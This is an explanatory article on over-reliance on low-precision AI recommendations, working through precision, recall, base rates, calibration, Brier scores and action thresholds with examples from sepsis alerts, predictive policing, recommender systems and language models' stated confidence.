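# Over-reliance on low-precision AI recommendations

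## What a low-precision recommendation is

Many AI systems screen large numbers of people, documents or events and pick out a few for a person to review. Hospitals use them to find patients who may be about to deteriorate, police forces use them to find possible suspects, and employers use them to find applicants worth interviewing. Such a system can do far better than chance and still be wrong about most of the cases it picks, usually because what it looks for is rare. A doctor, judge or manager who reads the pick as a confident forecast may treat, detain or dismiss somebody when the pick justified only a second look.

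Sepsis alerts are a useful first example because researchers have measured them closely. Sepsis is a runaway response to infection that damages the organs, and early antibiotics and fluids lower the risk of dying from it. Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic medical records, offers hospitals a machine-learning model that predicts sepsis by giving every patient a score from 0 to 100 every fifteen minutes. When the score passes a threshold set by the hospital, an alert prompts staff to consider treatment. Epic counted 731 hospitals using the current version in August 2025, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

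Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested that version on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston, without showing clinicians its scores. Patients developed sepsis in 3.3% of the stays. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation, the model flagged 62% of the sepsis cases, and 14.5% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. There were about six false alerts for every true one, but a flagged patient was still more than four times as likely to develop sepsis as a random patient. The study is a preprint, but its 14.5% falls within the range of 13% to 26% that Wong and colleagues found at four other health systems, where the model caught a similar share of cases.

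Alerts that are mostly wrong can still do good. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review, describes a randomised initiative in one emergency department, where a sepsis flag in the medical record and an automatic message to a pharmacist together cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) covers a much larger trial, in which Yaseen Arabi and colleagues followed 60,055 ward patients at five hospitals and found fewer deaths where the wards screened electronically. A meta-analysis from the same year, *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where departments had such alerts, though this is an association and better departments may install them sooner.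 The alerts differ from study to study. The emergency-department initiative, as the review describes it, compared patients who had sepsis, so it measured the benefit to true cases but not any harm to patients who were falsely flagged.

### A suggestion and a forecast

A recommendation is an output that proposes a case, an option or an action for attention, such as "Look at this patient", without a tested claim about how likely it is to be right. A forecast states how probable an outcome is, such as "This patient has a 14% chance of developing sepsis". A hospital can check a thousand of these 14% forecasts by seeing whether about 140 of the patients developed sepsis. Statisticians call this agreement between forecasts and outcomes calibration.

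The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, divide outputs slightly differently, into predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. In the guidelines, a prediction is any estimate of an unknown value from known ones, whether or not it comes with a probability. A recommendation is a suggested action, product or service, or a potential decision, such as a candidate to hire, that people will then evaluate. Under the guidelines, recommendations become decisions if an organisation applies them automatically. This can happen without any change in the output, as when software that used to give a recruiter a shortlist to review starts sending the rejections itself.

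A higher Epic score means a higher risk of sepsis, but Tuttle and colleagues warn that the score is not an absolute probability. Like some other outputs that look like forecasts, a score of 25 on a scale from 0 to 100 is easy to misread as a 25% chance. Their results support the warning. Every flagged patient had reached at least 25, so if the score were a percentage, at least a quarter of the flagged stays should have involved sepsis, but 14.5% did. The gap was similar at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, one of the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, where the flagged patients had scores of 37 or more and a quarter of them had sepsis.

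### Ten thousand cases

The arithmetic is easier to follow with round numbers. Take 10,000 cases, of which 1% are true: 100 patients who will develop sepsis, say, or 100 fraudulent insurance claims. A system catches 80% of the true cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Since 5% of 9,900 is 495, the full count looks like this:

| | True case | Not a true case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
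| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are true, here 1%. *Recall*, called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. *Precision*, called positive predictive value in medicine, is the share of flagged cases that are true, here 80 out of 575, or about 14%. *Lift* is precision divided by the base rate, and it measures how much better the system does than picking at random. Here lift is also about 14, but only because the base rate is 1%.

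The flag is right fourteen times as often as a random pick would be, but it is still wrong about six times in seven. Both figures are true, so a vendor can advertise the first and a critic can complain about the second without either being dishonest.

Designers may accept low precision when missing a relevant case is worse than raising a false alert. Precision and recall are the standard measures of document search, and the Stanford NLP Group's textbook chapter *Evaluation of unranked retrieval sets* compares two kinds of searcher to show when each matters more. People browsing the web want every result on the first page to be relevant and do not care what they miss. Paralegals and intelligence analysts care a great deal about what they miss, and will read through many irrelevant documents to avoid it. The two measures trade off. A system that returns every document has perfect recall but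 very low precision, and in a good system precision usually falls as the number of results grows. A hospital looking for sepsis, like the paralegal, cares most about what it misses, so it sets its threshold low and accepts the false alerts.

Precision belongs to a system and a population together. Move the system from the example to a place where true cases are more or less common, leave its recall at 80% and its rate of false flags at 5%, and the value of a flag changes out of recognition:

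| Base rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% | 6.4 |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | about 14% | about 14 |
| 0.1% | 8 | about 500 | about 1.6% | about 16 |

In all three rows, the system flags 80% of true cases and 5% of the others, so a flag multiplies the odds that a case is true by 16 (80 divided by 5). At a base rate of 10%, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 16 to 9, which is a 64% chance that the flag is right. At 1%, they rise from 1 to 99 to 16 to 99, or about 14%. At 0.1%, they rise from 1 to 999 to 16 to 999, or about 1.6%. Lift is highest in the bottom row, where a flag is least likely to be right. Someone told only that a system is "sixteen times better than chance" would also need the base rate to judge whether to believe its next flag.

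*Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (2016) followed an emergency-department model for fifteen months. At one of its settings, the model caught 80.1% of the cases and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the other patients, close to the rates in the invented example. Its precision was only 4.9%, mostly because severe sepsis was rare in that department (the figures imply a base rate of roughly 0.4%, lower than in the example). The department's triage nurses, who did their own screening, also had low precision. They caught 54.3% of the cases, and 6.1% of the patients they flagged had the condition.

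In practice, recall and the rate of false flags change when a system moves to a new site. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases and found a precision of 13% at the University of Michigan and 20% at MetroHealth in Cleveland. Precision was higher in Cleveland even though sepsis was less than half as common among the patients they counted there (1.8% against 4.1%), because the model wrongly flagged only 4% of patients without sepsis, compared with 17% in Michigan. The lift was about 3 in Michigan and 11 in Cleveland. A hospital therefore has to count its own cases to know how well its alert performs.

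Precision also depends on what is counted. The 14.5% figure from the Boston hospitals counts each stay as one case, however many scores the patient received. Tuttle and colleagues then went through the stays hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours. Measured that way, precision was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. They argue that the hourly count is closer to the experience of clinicians, who see alerts one at a time.

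### How accuracy hides the problem

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a system classifies correctly, is the figure most people ask for, but it is nearly useless here. In the example, the system correctly classifies 80 true cases and 9,405 others, which gives an accuracy of about 95%. A system that flags nobody correctly classifies all 9,900 of the others, so it is 99% accurate even though it misses every patient with sepsis. The Boston alert's published figures imply an accuracy of about 87%, whereas an alert that never fired would have scored 96.7%. When true cases are rare, accuracy depends mostly on the negatives, so a low-precision system can score lower than one that flags nobody.

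An early example of this mistake dates from 1884, when Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of three months of tornado forecasts for districts east of the Rocky Mountains. Murphy (1996) puts the results into a single table in *The Finley Affair*. Of Finley's 2,803 forecasts, 96.6% were correct. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Gilbert wrote that Finley's fallacy was to assume that the rare event and the common one were equally hard to forecast.

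Gilbert then asked how many tornadoes Finley would have predicted correctly by chance. Finley had predicted a tornado 100 times, and tornadoes had occurred on 51 of the 2,803 occasions, so 100 random predictions would have been right about twice. Finley was right 28 times. His precision was 28% and his recall 55%. The base rate was 1.8%, which gives a lift of about 15. Finley had skill, but 72 of his 100 tornado predictions were still false alarms.

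Murphy notes that Finley's bulletins said only whether conditions in a district were "favorable for tornadoes" or unfavorable. Finley counted them as forecasts of a tornado or of no tornado only when he scored them. "Favorable" was sound advice as a warning to watch the sky, but the same word was wrong nearly three times in four when read as a prediction that a tornado was coming.

Even specialists can confuse how much better forecasts are than no forecast with how far to believe them. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a teaching page from an Australian weather-research centre, works out several better measures from the same table, including the odds ratio, which compares the odds of a tornado after a "yes" with the odds after a "no". The ratio is about 45. The page wrongly explains this as odds of roughly 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a hit and not a false alarm, when the actual odds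 were 28 to 72.

### Relying too much and too little

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies of people working with AI advice, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. It distinguishes both from trust, which is an attitude, while reliance is a behavior. A person who distrusts a system may still have to rely on it.

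These definitions work well enough for a single yes-or-no answer, but they need an addition when a flag is usually wrong. A doctor who examines all 575 flagged patients has in a sense accepted 495 incorrect flags, but is using the alert as intended. A doctor who starts treatment on all 575 as though the diagnosis were settled gives the flags too much weight in every case, including the 80 in which the patient does have sepsis. Over-reliance therefore means following advice that is wrong, *or* giving advice more weight than its record supports. Under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right, or giving advice less weight than its record supports. Ward staff are under-relying if they notice that most alerts are false and stop checking any of them, and they lose whatever warning the alert could have given for 80 of the 100 patients with sepsis.

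Automation bias is one cause of over-reliance. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. People with this bias may also stop looking for such information. The report describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they already thought well of AI.

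The bias can affect how people respond to a missing flag as well as to a flag. Older research on aviation and monitoring tasks, which Bengio and colleagues cite, found that people acted on a system's bad advice and also overlooked problems it had failed to report. In the example, 20 of the 9,425 patients without a flag will develop sepsis, about one in 470. That risk is low, so a nurse may reasonably spend less time on these patients. But if the nurse assumes that patients without a flag are healthy, and explains away a fever for that reason, the 20 who develop sepsis will go untreated.

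Whether a flag like this one helps or harms depends on three things. The first is what the output claims and whether anyone has tested that claim. The second is how the person deciding comes to treat a suggestion to look closer as a statement of fact. The third is what keeps the flag advisory once a hospital, a court or a company has organized its daily work around it.

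## How recommenders and forecasting systems are built and judged

What an output claims depends largely on what its makers trained the system to do. Many recommenders learn only an order. An online shop, for example, keeps a record of which products its customers clicked on and which they passed over. Its engineers feed the model pairs of products, one clicked and one ignored, and adjust it until the clicked product usually gets the higher score. The pairwise ranking loss measures how far the model still has to go on a given pair:

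loss = −log σ(s_i − s_j)

Here s_i is the score of the clicked product and s_j is the score of the ignored one. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the two scores are 2.6 and 1.6, the difference is 1, σ(1) is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.31.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Subtracting 3 from both gives −0.4 and −1.4, but the difference is still 1 and the loss is still 0.31. *Explain then Rank* (2024), a paper on systems that rank text, points out that the popular losses for whole lists have the same property as those for pairs. Training therefore does not favour one set of scores over the other. Suppose the shop's software displays each score on a scale from 0 to 1, using the logistic function. The clicked product shows 0.93 before the subtraction and 0.40 after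 it, although the order of the products has not changed, so a score of 0.93 from such a system need not mean a 93% chance of a click.

Other recommenders are trained to predict something closer to a probability, such as the chance of a click, but their numbers can still be far off. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (2026), which describes the company's search engine, attributes this partly to sampling. When true cases are rare, engineers often discard most of the others before training. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, the system flags 80% of the 100 true cases and 5% of the other 9,900. If engineers keep only 100 of those 9,900, the system flags 80 true cases and 5 false ones, so 94% of flagged cases are true. A model could learn that figure correctly from the balanced sample and then be used in a hospital where the right figure is 14%.

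### Judging a list

Developers usually judge a recommender by the top of its list. Precision at k is the share of the first k items that are relevant. For example, if a viewer likes three of the first ten films, precision at 10 is 30%. Film recommenders used to be judged by the error in their predicted star ratings, and Netflix once offered a prize for cutting its error by 10%. Researchers moved to precision and recall because rating error did not match what users experienced, according to *Exploiting recommendation confidence in decision-aware recommender systems* (Mesas and Bellogín, 2020).

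A recommender can easily raise its precision at k by recommending less. Mesas and Bellogín built recommenders that withhold recommendations when their estimates are uncertain. Precision rose considerably, but the systems served fewer users and recommended fewer distinct items. Mesas and Bellogín note that, at the extreme, a system could reach very high precision by recommending one item to one person.

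A figure such as 30% means little without comparing it with random picks, which gives the lift, or with the method the new system would replace. A recommender that is often wrong can still be worth a lot of money if it is wrong less often than the alternative. Narayanan and Salganik (2020), in *Limits to prediction*, notes for a course at Princeton, give targeted advertising as a case where predictions are useful despite low absolute accuracy. If an advertiser gets two clicks per thousand showings instead of one, 998 showings still produce no click, but the return on the same budget has doubled.

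Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) warn in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, a critique of their own field, that poor tuning can make one method look better than another when it is not. They also object that most tests use old records, which reward a system for finding items that people had already found. If the system recommends an item that a user would have loved but never saw, the test counts it as a mistake. Published precision figures can therefore make a recommender look worse than it is, as well as better.

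### Judging a probability

People can check a system's forecasts without comparing them with another system's. The first check is calibration, which means that of all the cases given probability p, a share p should come true. Few cases get exactly the same probability, so analysts usually sort forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the observed frequency. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin.

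Calibration alone is a weak test. A system that gave each of the 10,000 patients a 1% chance of sepsis would be perfectly calibrated but would not help in choosing whom to examine. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly notes that a language model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence has no calibration error, even though it assigns the same confidence to right and wrong answers.

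The Brier score measures more than calibration. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. In the example, 80 of the 575 flagged cases are true. A system that states 14% for every flagged case has a squared error of 0.86² on each of the 80 true cases and 0.14² on each of the other 495, which averages 0.12. A system that states 90% for every flagged case has squared errors of 0.1² and 0.9², which average 0.70.

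| Probability stated for every flagged case | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.14 |
| 14% | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.70 |

Algebra shows why stating 14% gives the best average score. If a share q of the cases are true, the average score for stating p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term is 0.12 for these cases, whatever the forecaster states. The first term is a penalty for misstating the probability, and it is zero only when p equals q. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule, because forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Accuracy lacks this property, because if any forecast below 50% counts as a "no", stating 1% earns the same credit as stating 49%.

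The Brier score does not account for the harm of missing sepsis, so predicting 0% for every flagged patient scores only slightly worse than predicting 14%. The score also looks deceptively good when events are rare. Over all 10,000 patients, predicting 1% for everyone scores 0.0099, while predicting 14% for flagged patients and 0.2% for the rest scores 0.0089. Both scores look excellent, although the flag improves the score by about a tenth. A Brier score, like precision, should therefore be compared with a simple baseline.

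If an alert gives a 14% chance of sepsis and that forecast is accurate, about six of every seven patients who trigger it will not develop sepsis, so its precision is low. An alert that shows only "sepsis" may flag exactly the same patients, but it gives the hospital no probability to test.

### Predictive policing, counted two ways

Police forces in the 2010s bought software that marked small areas on a map where crime was likely, and its history shows how much the two kinds of test can differ. In *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) tried such a method with police in Los Angeles and Kent, England. The method, borrowed from the study of earthquakes, uses the past year's crimes to estimate a background crime rate for each square of 150 by 150 metres. Every new crime raises the rate in its square for a while, as an earthquake raises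 the risk of aftershocks. For each twelve-hour shift, the software ranked the squares and mapped the top twenty, and a human crime analyst also chose twenty.

To compare the algorithm's choices with the analyst's, Mohler and colleagues counted crimes in boxes that officers had not received, so that patrols could not affect the result. In the Southwest Division of Los Angeles, 46 of 986 burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles (4.7%) happened in the algorithm's boxes, compared with 2.1% in the analyst's. Random boxes would have contained about 1%. The algorithm's share was 2.2 times the analyst's, and in the two Kent districts the ratios were 1.4 and 1.7.

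The trial's evidence on preventing crime is weaker. In Los Angeles, crime fell as officers spent more time in the algorithm's boxes, and the estimated drop at average patrol levels was 7.4%. The estimate for the analysts' boxes was about half as large and not statistically significant, but the difference between the two estimates is smaller than its standard error. Two of the researchers, George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, had co-founded PredPol, which sold predictive policing to police forces.

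In 2023, journalists checked the record of PredPol, by then renamed Geolitica, in Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) covers 23,631 predictions from February to December 2018. Fewer than 100 of them, under half a percent, matched a reported crime of the predicted type in the predicted place and shift. The companion article, The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), gives match rates of 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries. The journalists drew the predicted areas slightly too large, which favoured the company, and left out the few that officers had visited. They could count only reported crimes, so the true rates may be somewhat higher. Geolitica was by then about to close, and Plainfield's police said they had never used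 the software to direct patrols.

A method that doubled the analysts' results and a product that was wrong more than 99% of the time sound like different things. Most of the difference comes from what each group counted. Mohler and colleagues divided the crimes inside boxes by all crimes, which is recall, whereas The Markup divided the boxes with a crime by all boxes, which is precision. Both publications contain enough figures to work out the other measure:

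| | Los Angeles, Southwest Division (2012–13) | Plainfield (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of crimes that fell in a box | 4.7% | 10% |
| Share of boxes that had a crime | about 1% | under 0.5% |
| Compared with a human analyst | 2.2 times as good | no comparison |

The Los Angeles precision is 46 crimes divided by roughly 4,680 boxes (forty a day for 117 days). The algorithm beat the analyst, but about 99 in 100 of its boxes saw no crime of the kinds the trial covered. The Plainfield recall is the 34 crimes the software matched divided by the 336 crimes of the types it covered. The cities, crimes and box sizes differ, so the columns don't show which system was better, but they show that both results can be true.

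Precision in Plainfield could not have been high, because the software produced 80 boxes a day and the city recorded about one relevant crime a day. Even if each of the 336 crimes had fallen in a different box, only 1.4% of the boxes would have been correct. This is the base-rate problem again, made worse by the number of boxes.

Precision is a fair test of boxes sold as predictions. The Markup prefers it because officers have to visit a box before any crime happens, so they spend time on every empty one. If a box is only a suggestion for where to spend twenty spare minutes, a better test is whether it beats the officers' own choice, which nobody measured in Plainfield. Ana Lalley, police chief of Elgin, Illinois, a former customer, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many of her officers believed their own experience led them to similar predictions. If they were right, the software added little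 even as a recommender.

The Los Angeles system could in principle have produced forecasts, because it calculated a crime rate for every square that someone could have checked against events. But officers received only a map of the top twenty squares, and the published accuracy results concern which squares made the list. For future versions, Mohler and colleagues suggested training methods from search engines that concentrate on the top of the ranking. Such training might capture more crimes in the listed squares, but the system would no longer produce rates that could be checked against events.

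### Turning a score into a forecast

Recalibration turns a ranking score into a forecast. Engineers take cases that the model did not train on, measure how often the outcome occurred in each range of scores, and fit a curve from scores to probabilities. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, p = σ(a·s + b), by choosing a and b. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. The simplest method replaces each score with the observed frequency in its bin. None of these methods moves a lower-scored case above a higher-scored one.

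Advertising companies have a strong reason to calibrate their models, because they multiply the probability of a click by the price an advertiser will pay for one. Suppose one advertisement has a 1% chance of a click and pays $2 per click, and another has a 3% chance and pays $1. The second earns more per showing, 3 cents against 2. If the model scores them at 10% and 12%, it ranks the chances correctly, but the first appears to earn 20 cents against 12, so the company shows the wrong one. *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (2022) describes an early advertising system that trained on pairs and then used Platt scaling to get probabilities. LinkedIn's search engine now has an isotonic recalibration layer, and *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* reports that the ratio of observed to expected outcomes moved closer to 1 after engineers added it.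 In *Unconstrained Monotonic Calibration of Predictions in Deep Ranking Systems*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fit a more flexible curve that can differ with the features of each case, and the Chinese video company Kuaishou uses it in its search system.

Recalibration holds for the population that supplied the outcomes. A hospital with a base rate of 1% could correctly relabel the flag in the earlier example as "14%". If a second hospital with a base rate of 0.1% copied the label, the forecast would be almost nine times too high, because the true figure there would be about 1.6%. The correction is simple when only the base rate differs. Harrell (2017), a biostatistician at Vanderbilt University, points out in the essay *Classification vs. Prediction* that one can adapt a logistic regression model to a new base rate by changing only its intercept, which multiplies everyone's odds by the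 same factor.

Shifting the intercept fails if the model also separates sick from healthy patients better at one hospital than at the other, as the Epic sepsis model did in Cleveland compared with Michigan. The second hospital would then have to collect its own outcomes and fit a new curve. Even at a single site, the relation between scores and outcomes may change over time. Narayanan and Salganik call this drift. They give the example of influenza models built before 2020, which may need adjusting because covid-19 changed how people respond to epidemics. Using a forecast can also change the outcome. For example, a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest makes them more likely to default.

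### A chatbot's stated confidence

The precision of a chatbot's answer is harder to judge, because the answer usually comes as fluent prose with no probability, and fluency doesn't measure how likely it is to be right. A user can ask for a percentage and will get one, but *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, objects that the percentage is just more generated text. It argues that a language model has learned how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do.

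Evidence from small models supports the objection. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with three to nine billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy in its tests. One of the models, Google's Gemma-3-4B, answered 15.7% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 78 points.

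Larger models do much better. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to answer 200 multiple-choice questions and give the probability that each answer was right. Some questions needed careful arithmetic or spatial reasoning, and others were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best Brier score, 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model, came last with 0.367.

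The researchers compare these scores with 0.1875, the expected score for someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence. Five models did worse, but this baseline is harsh because guessers know they will usually be wrong, which makes their results easy to forecast. A model that gets 67% of its answers right and always states 67% would score 0.22, worse than the guesser, although it is perfectly calibrated. If each model is instead compared with the score it would get by always stating its own accuracy, four of the five come close to that baseline or beat it. Only Flash-Lite does much worse, at 0.367 against about 0.25.

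Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, also found that stated confidence was informative. They gave 99 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong answer from the same model about 95% of the time. This figure is rough because each model made only eight or nine mistakes. Stated confidence also depended on how the researchers asked for it. When they kept the answers fixed and reworded the request for a probability, the stated confidence crossed an 80% threshold for between 4% and 9% of the answers. Asking the question again was a poorer check, because DeepSeek repeated four of its nine mistakes in all three further attempts.

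Part of the problem may be how a model reports what it has computed. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside the models it examined, but this signal was almost unrelated to the confidence they stated. Steering the stated number towards the internal signal reduced the calibration error. This suggests that developers can improve stated confidence, though users of an ordinary chatbot have no access to the signal. For them, "I am 90% sure" is part of a recommendation rather than a forecast until somebody has tested that model, with that wording, on questions like theirs.

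### Who weighs the costs

Harrell argues that a system should output probabilities even when the user has to make a yes-or-no choice. A yes-or-no output combines an estimate of how likely the event is with a judgement about how bad each kind of mistake would be, and the developer has made that judgement in advance for every user. For example, Harrell wants to weigh the small nuisance of carrying an umbrella against the chance of getting wet, which he cannot do if the forecast is simply "it will rain today".

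Harrell argues that many medical choices have more than two options, although doctors often say they need a yes or a no because they must either treat or not treat. When the probability is in the middle, the best decision may be to order another test, or to start a drug at a low dose and review it later. A bare "yes" doesn't show whether the case was a close call. When the choice really is binary, Harrell would leave it to the doctor at the bedside, who knows the consequences for that patient.

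A stronger reply is that busy people need a short list. Ward staff can't read 10,000 probabilities, and a patrol can visit only so many streets. Harrell partly accepts this. He writes that a marketer who can afford to contact n people should sort customers by their estimated probability of buying and take the top n. The budget then sets the cutoff, and nobody has to label the remaining customers as people who will not buy. The marketer also still has the probabilities, which the Los Angeles officers did not have for their twenty boxes.

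A list of fixed length is always full, even when some of its suggestions are weak. Harrell's marketer can mostly ignore this drawback, but on a quiet night the police map still shows twenty boxes, and the twentieth looks the same as the first. The software could hold back weak suggestions, as Mesas and Bellogín's recommenders do, and show fewer boxes. Someone would then have to set a cut-off by deciding how many wasted patrols one prevented burglary is worth.

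## How much certainty an action needs

If a police force would accept up to twenty wasted patrols to prevent one burglary, it should send a patrol wherever the chance of preventing a burglary is better than 1 in 21, or about 5%. The threshold for every other action likewise depends on how much harm the action does when the flag is false and how much good it does when the flag is true.

Let C be the net loss from acting on a false flag and B the net gain from acting on a true one, both compared with not acting. If the flag is true with probability p, the average result of acting is

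pB − (1 − p)C

This is positive when p is greater than C/(C + B), the action threshold. The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to B, so both can be measured in any shared unit.

The flag in the earlier example has a precision of 14%, so about one in seven flagged patients has sepsis. Suppose a nurse's bedside check gains 20 units if the patient has sepsis and loses 1 if not. The threshold is 1/21, or about 5%, so the nurse should check every flagged patient. Now suppose a drastic treatment also gains 20 in a true case but loses 10 in a false one. Its threshold is 10/30, or about 33%, so the same flag does not justify it. For every seven flagged patients, checking them all gains about 20 and loses 6, while treating them all gains about 20 and loses 60.

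*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) gives an example using ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Using rough but realistic numbers, the paper assumes that 95 of every 100 women with a missed cancer die or become severely ill, as do 15 of every 100 whose cancer is treated in time and 5 of every 100 who have surgery for a benign tumour. B is then 95 − 15 = 80 and C is 5, which gives a threshold of 5/85, or about 6%. At that threshold, the model catches 98% of the cancers. Minimising the number of mistakes in the same data would have set the threshold at 31% and caught 88%, because that method treats a missed cancer as no worse than an unnecessary operation.

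The right threshold depends on the action, so one model can need several. Wynants and colleagues would require a higher probability before surgery than before a scan. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026) gives an extreme example. It tested predictions of death among neurological intensive-care patients, and nearly 70% of those the model classed as high risk survived to leave hospital. A 30% risk of death is a good reason to watch a patient closely, but the paper warns against using the flag to limit or withdraw treatment, where C could be the life of a patient who would have recovered.

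Precision is also an average over the flagged cases, and those that barely trigger the flag are usually less likely to be true positives. The emergency-department model in *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* raised an alert when its predicted probability reached 5%. If those predictions had been calibrated, every flagged patient would have had at least a 5% risk, and the average would have been well above that. The precision was 5.8%, so the patients near the cut-off probably had a risk well below 5%.

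### Adding a second piece of evidence

When a disease is too likely to ignore but not likely enough to justify treatment, a doctor can look for more evidence. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) turns this into a rule with two probability thresholds. Below the lower threshold, the doctor neither tests nor treats. Above the upper one, the doctor treats without testing. Between them, the doctor tests and uses the result to decide whether to treat.

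Suppose a second test is positive in 80% of patients with sepsis and 8% of patients without it. The earlier example had 575 flagged patients, 80 with sepsis and 495 without. The second test is positive for 64 of the 80 and about 40 of the 495, so 64 of the 104 patients with two positive results have sepsis. This raises the probability of sepsis from 14% to about 62%, well above the 33% needed for the drastic treatment. Because the second test is ten times more likely to be positive in a patient with sepsis, a positive result multiplies the odds by ten, from 80:495 to 800:495. Among the 471 patients whose second test is negative, 16 have sepsis, or 3.4%.

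If the test costs 1 unit per patient, the three possible policies for the 575 flagged patients compare as follows:

| Policy | Gain from true cases | Loss from false cases | Cost of testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everybody flagged | 1,600 | 4,950 | 0 | −3,350 |
| Test, then treat the positives | 1,280 | 400 | 575 | 305 |

With these numbers, Pauker and Kassirer's lower threshold is about 11%. It is higher than the 5% for a simple check because this test misses one true case in five and leads to harmful treatment for some healthy patients. In a hospital with a base rate of 0.1%, the same system's flags would have a precision of 1.6%, which is too low to justify the test.

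The calculation works only if, among patients already flagged, the second test is still ten times more likely to be positive in those with sepsis than in those without. Running the same model again on the same data gives a positive result for all 575 patients, and the probability stays at 14%. Partial overlap between tests is harder to notice. Perhaps the model wrongly flagged many of the 495 because they had a fever and a fast pulse. A second test that relies on the same signs might be positive for 40% of them instead of 8%. Two positive results would then mean a 24% chance of sepsis, but a doctor who assumed the tests were independent would estimate 62%. Police face the same problem when they build a photo line-up around a face-recognition match, because the witness sees someone the software chose for looking like the culprit.

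### Net benefit

The action threshold also gives hospitals a way to score a whole system. The score is called net benefit, and for n patients it is

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × C/B

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares this to the profit of a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars. The importer needs an exchange rate to subtract costs from income, and C/B is the exchange rate between false positives and true positives. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer accepts up to nine unnecessary biopsies, so C/B is 1/9 and the threshold is 10%.

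Net benefit is measured in true positives. In the 10,000-patient example, the bedside check has an exchange rate of 1/20, so the 495 false flags cancel out about 25 of the 80 true ones. The flag is worth as much as finding 55 cases with no false alarms. That figure has to be compared with the two policies that need no model, which are to act on everybody and to act on nobody:

| Net benefit, in true cases per 10,000 patients | Bedside check | Drastic treatment |
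|---|---|---|
| Act on flagged patients | 55 | −168 |
| Act on everybody | −395 | −4,850 |
| Act on nobody | 0 | 0 |

A model can rank patients well and still do badly on this measure. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every prediction of a prostate-cancer model by ten. The ranking would not change, but a man with a 40% risk would hear that his risk was 4% and would probably refuse the biopsy. A model can also be unhelpful at very low thresholds. In their example, a patient who would accept a biopsy at a 2% risk does better to have one straight away than to rely on the model.

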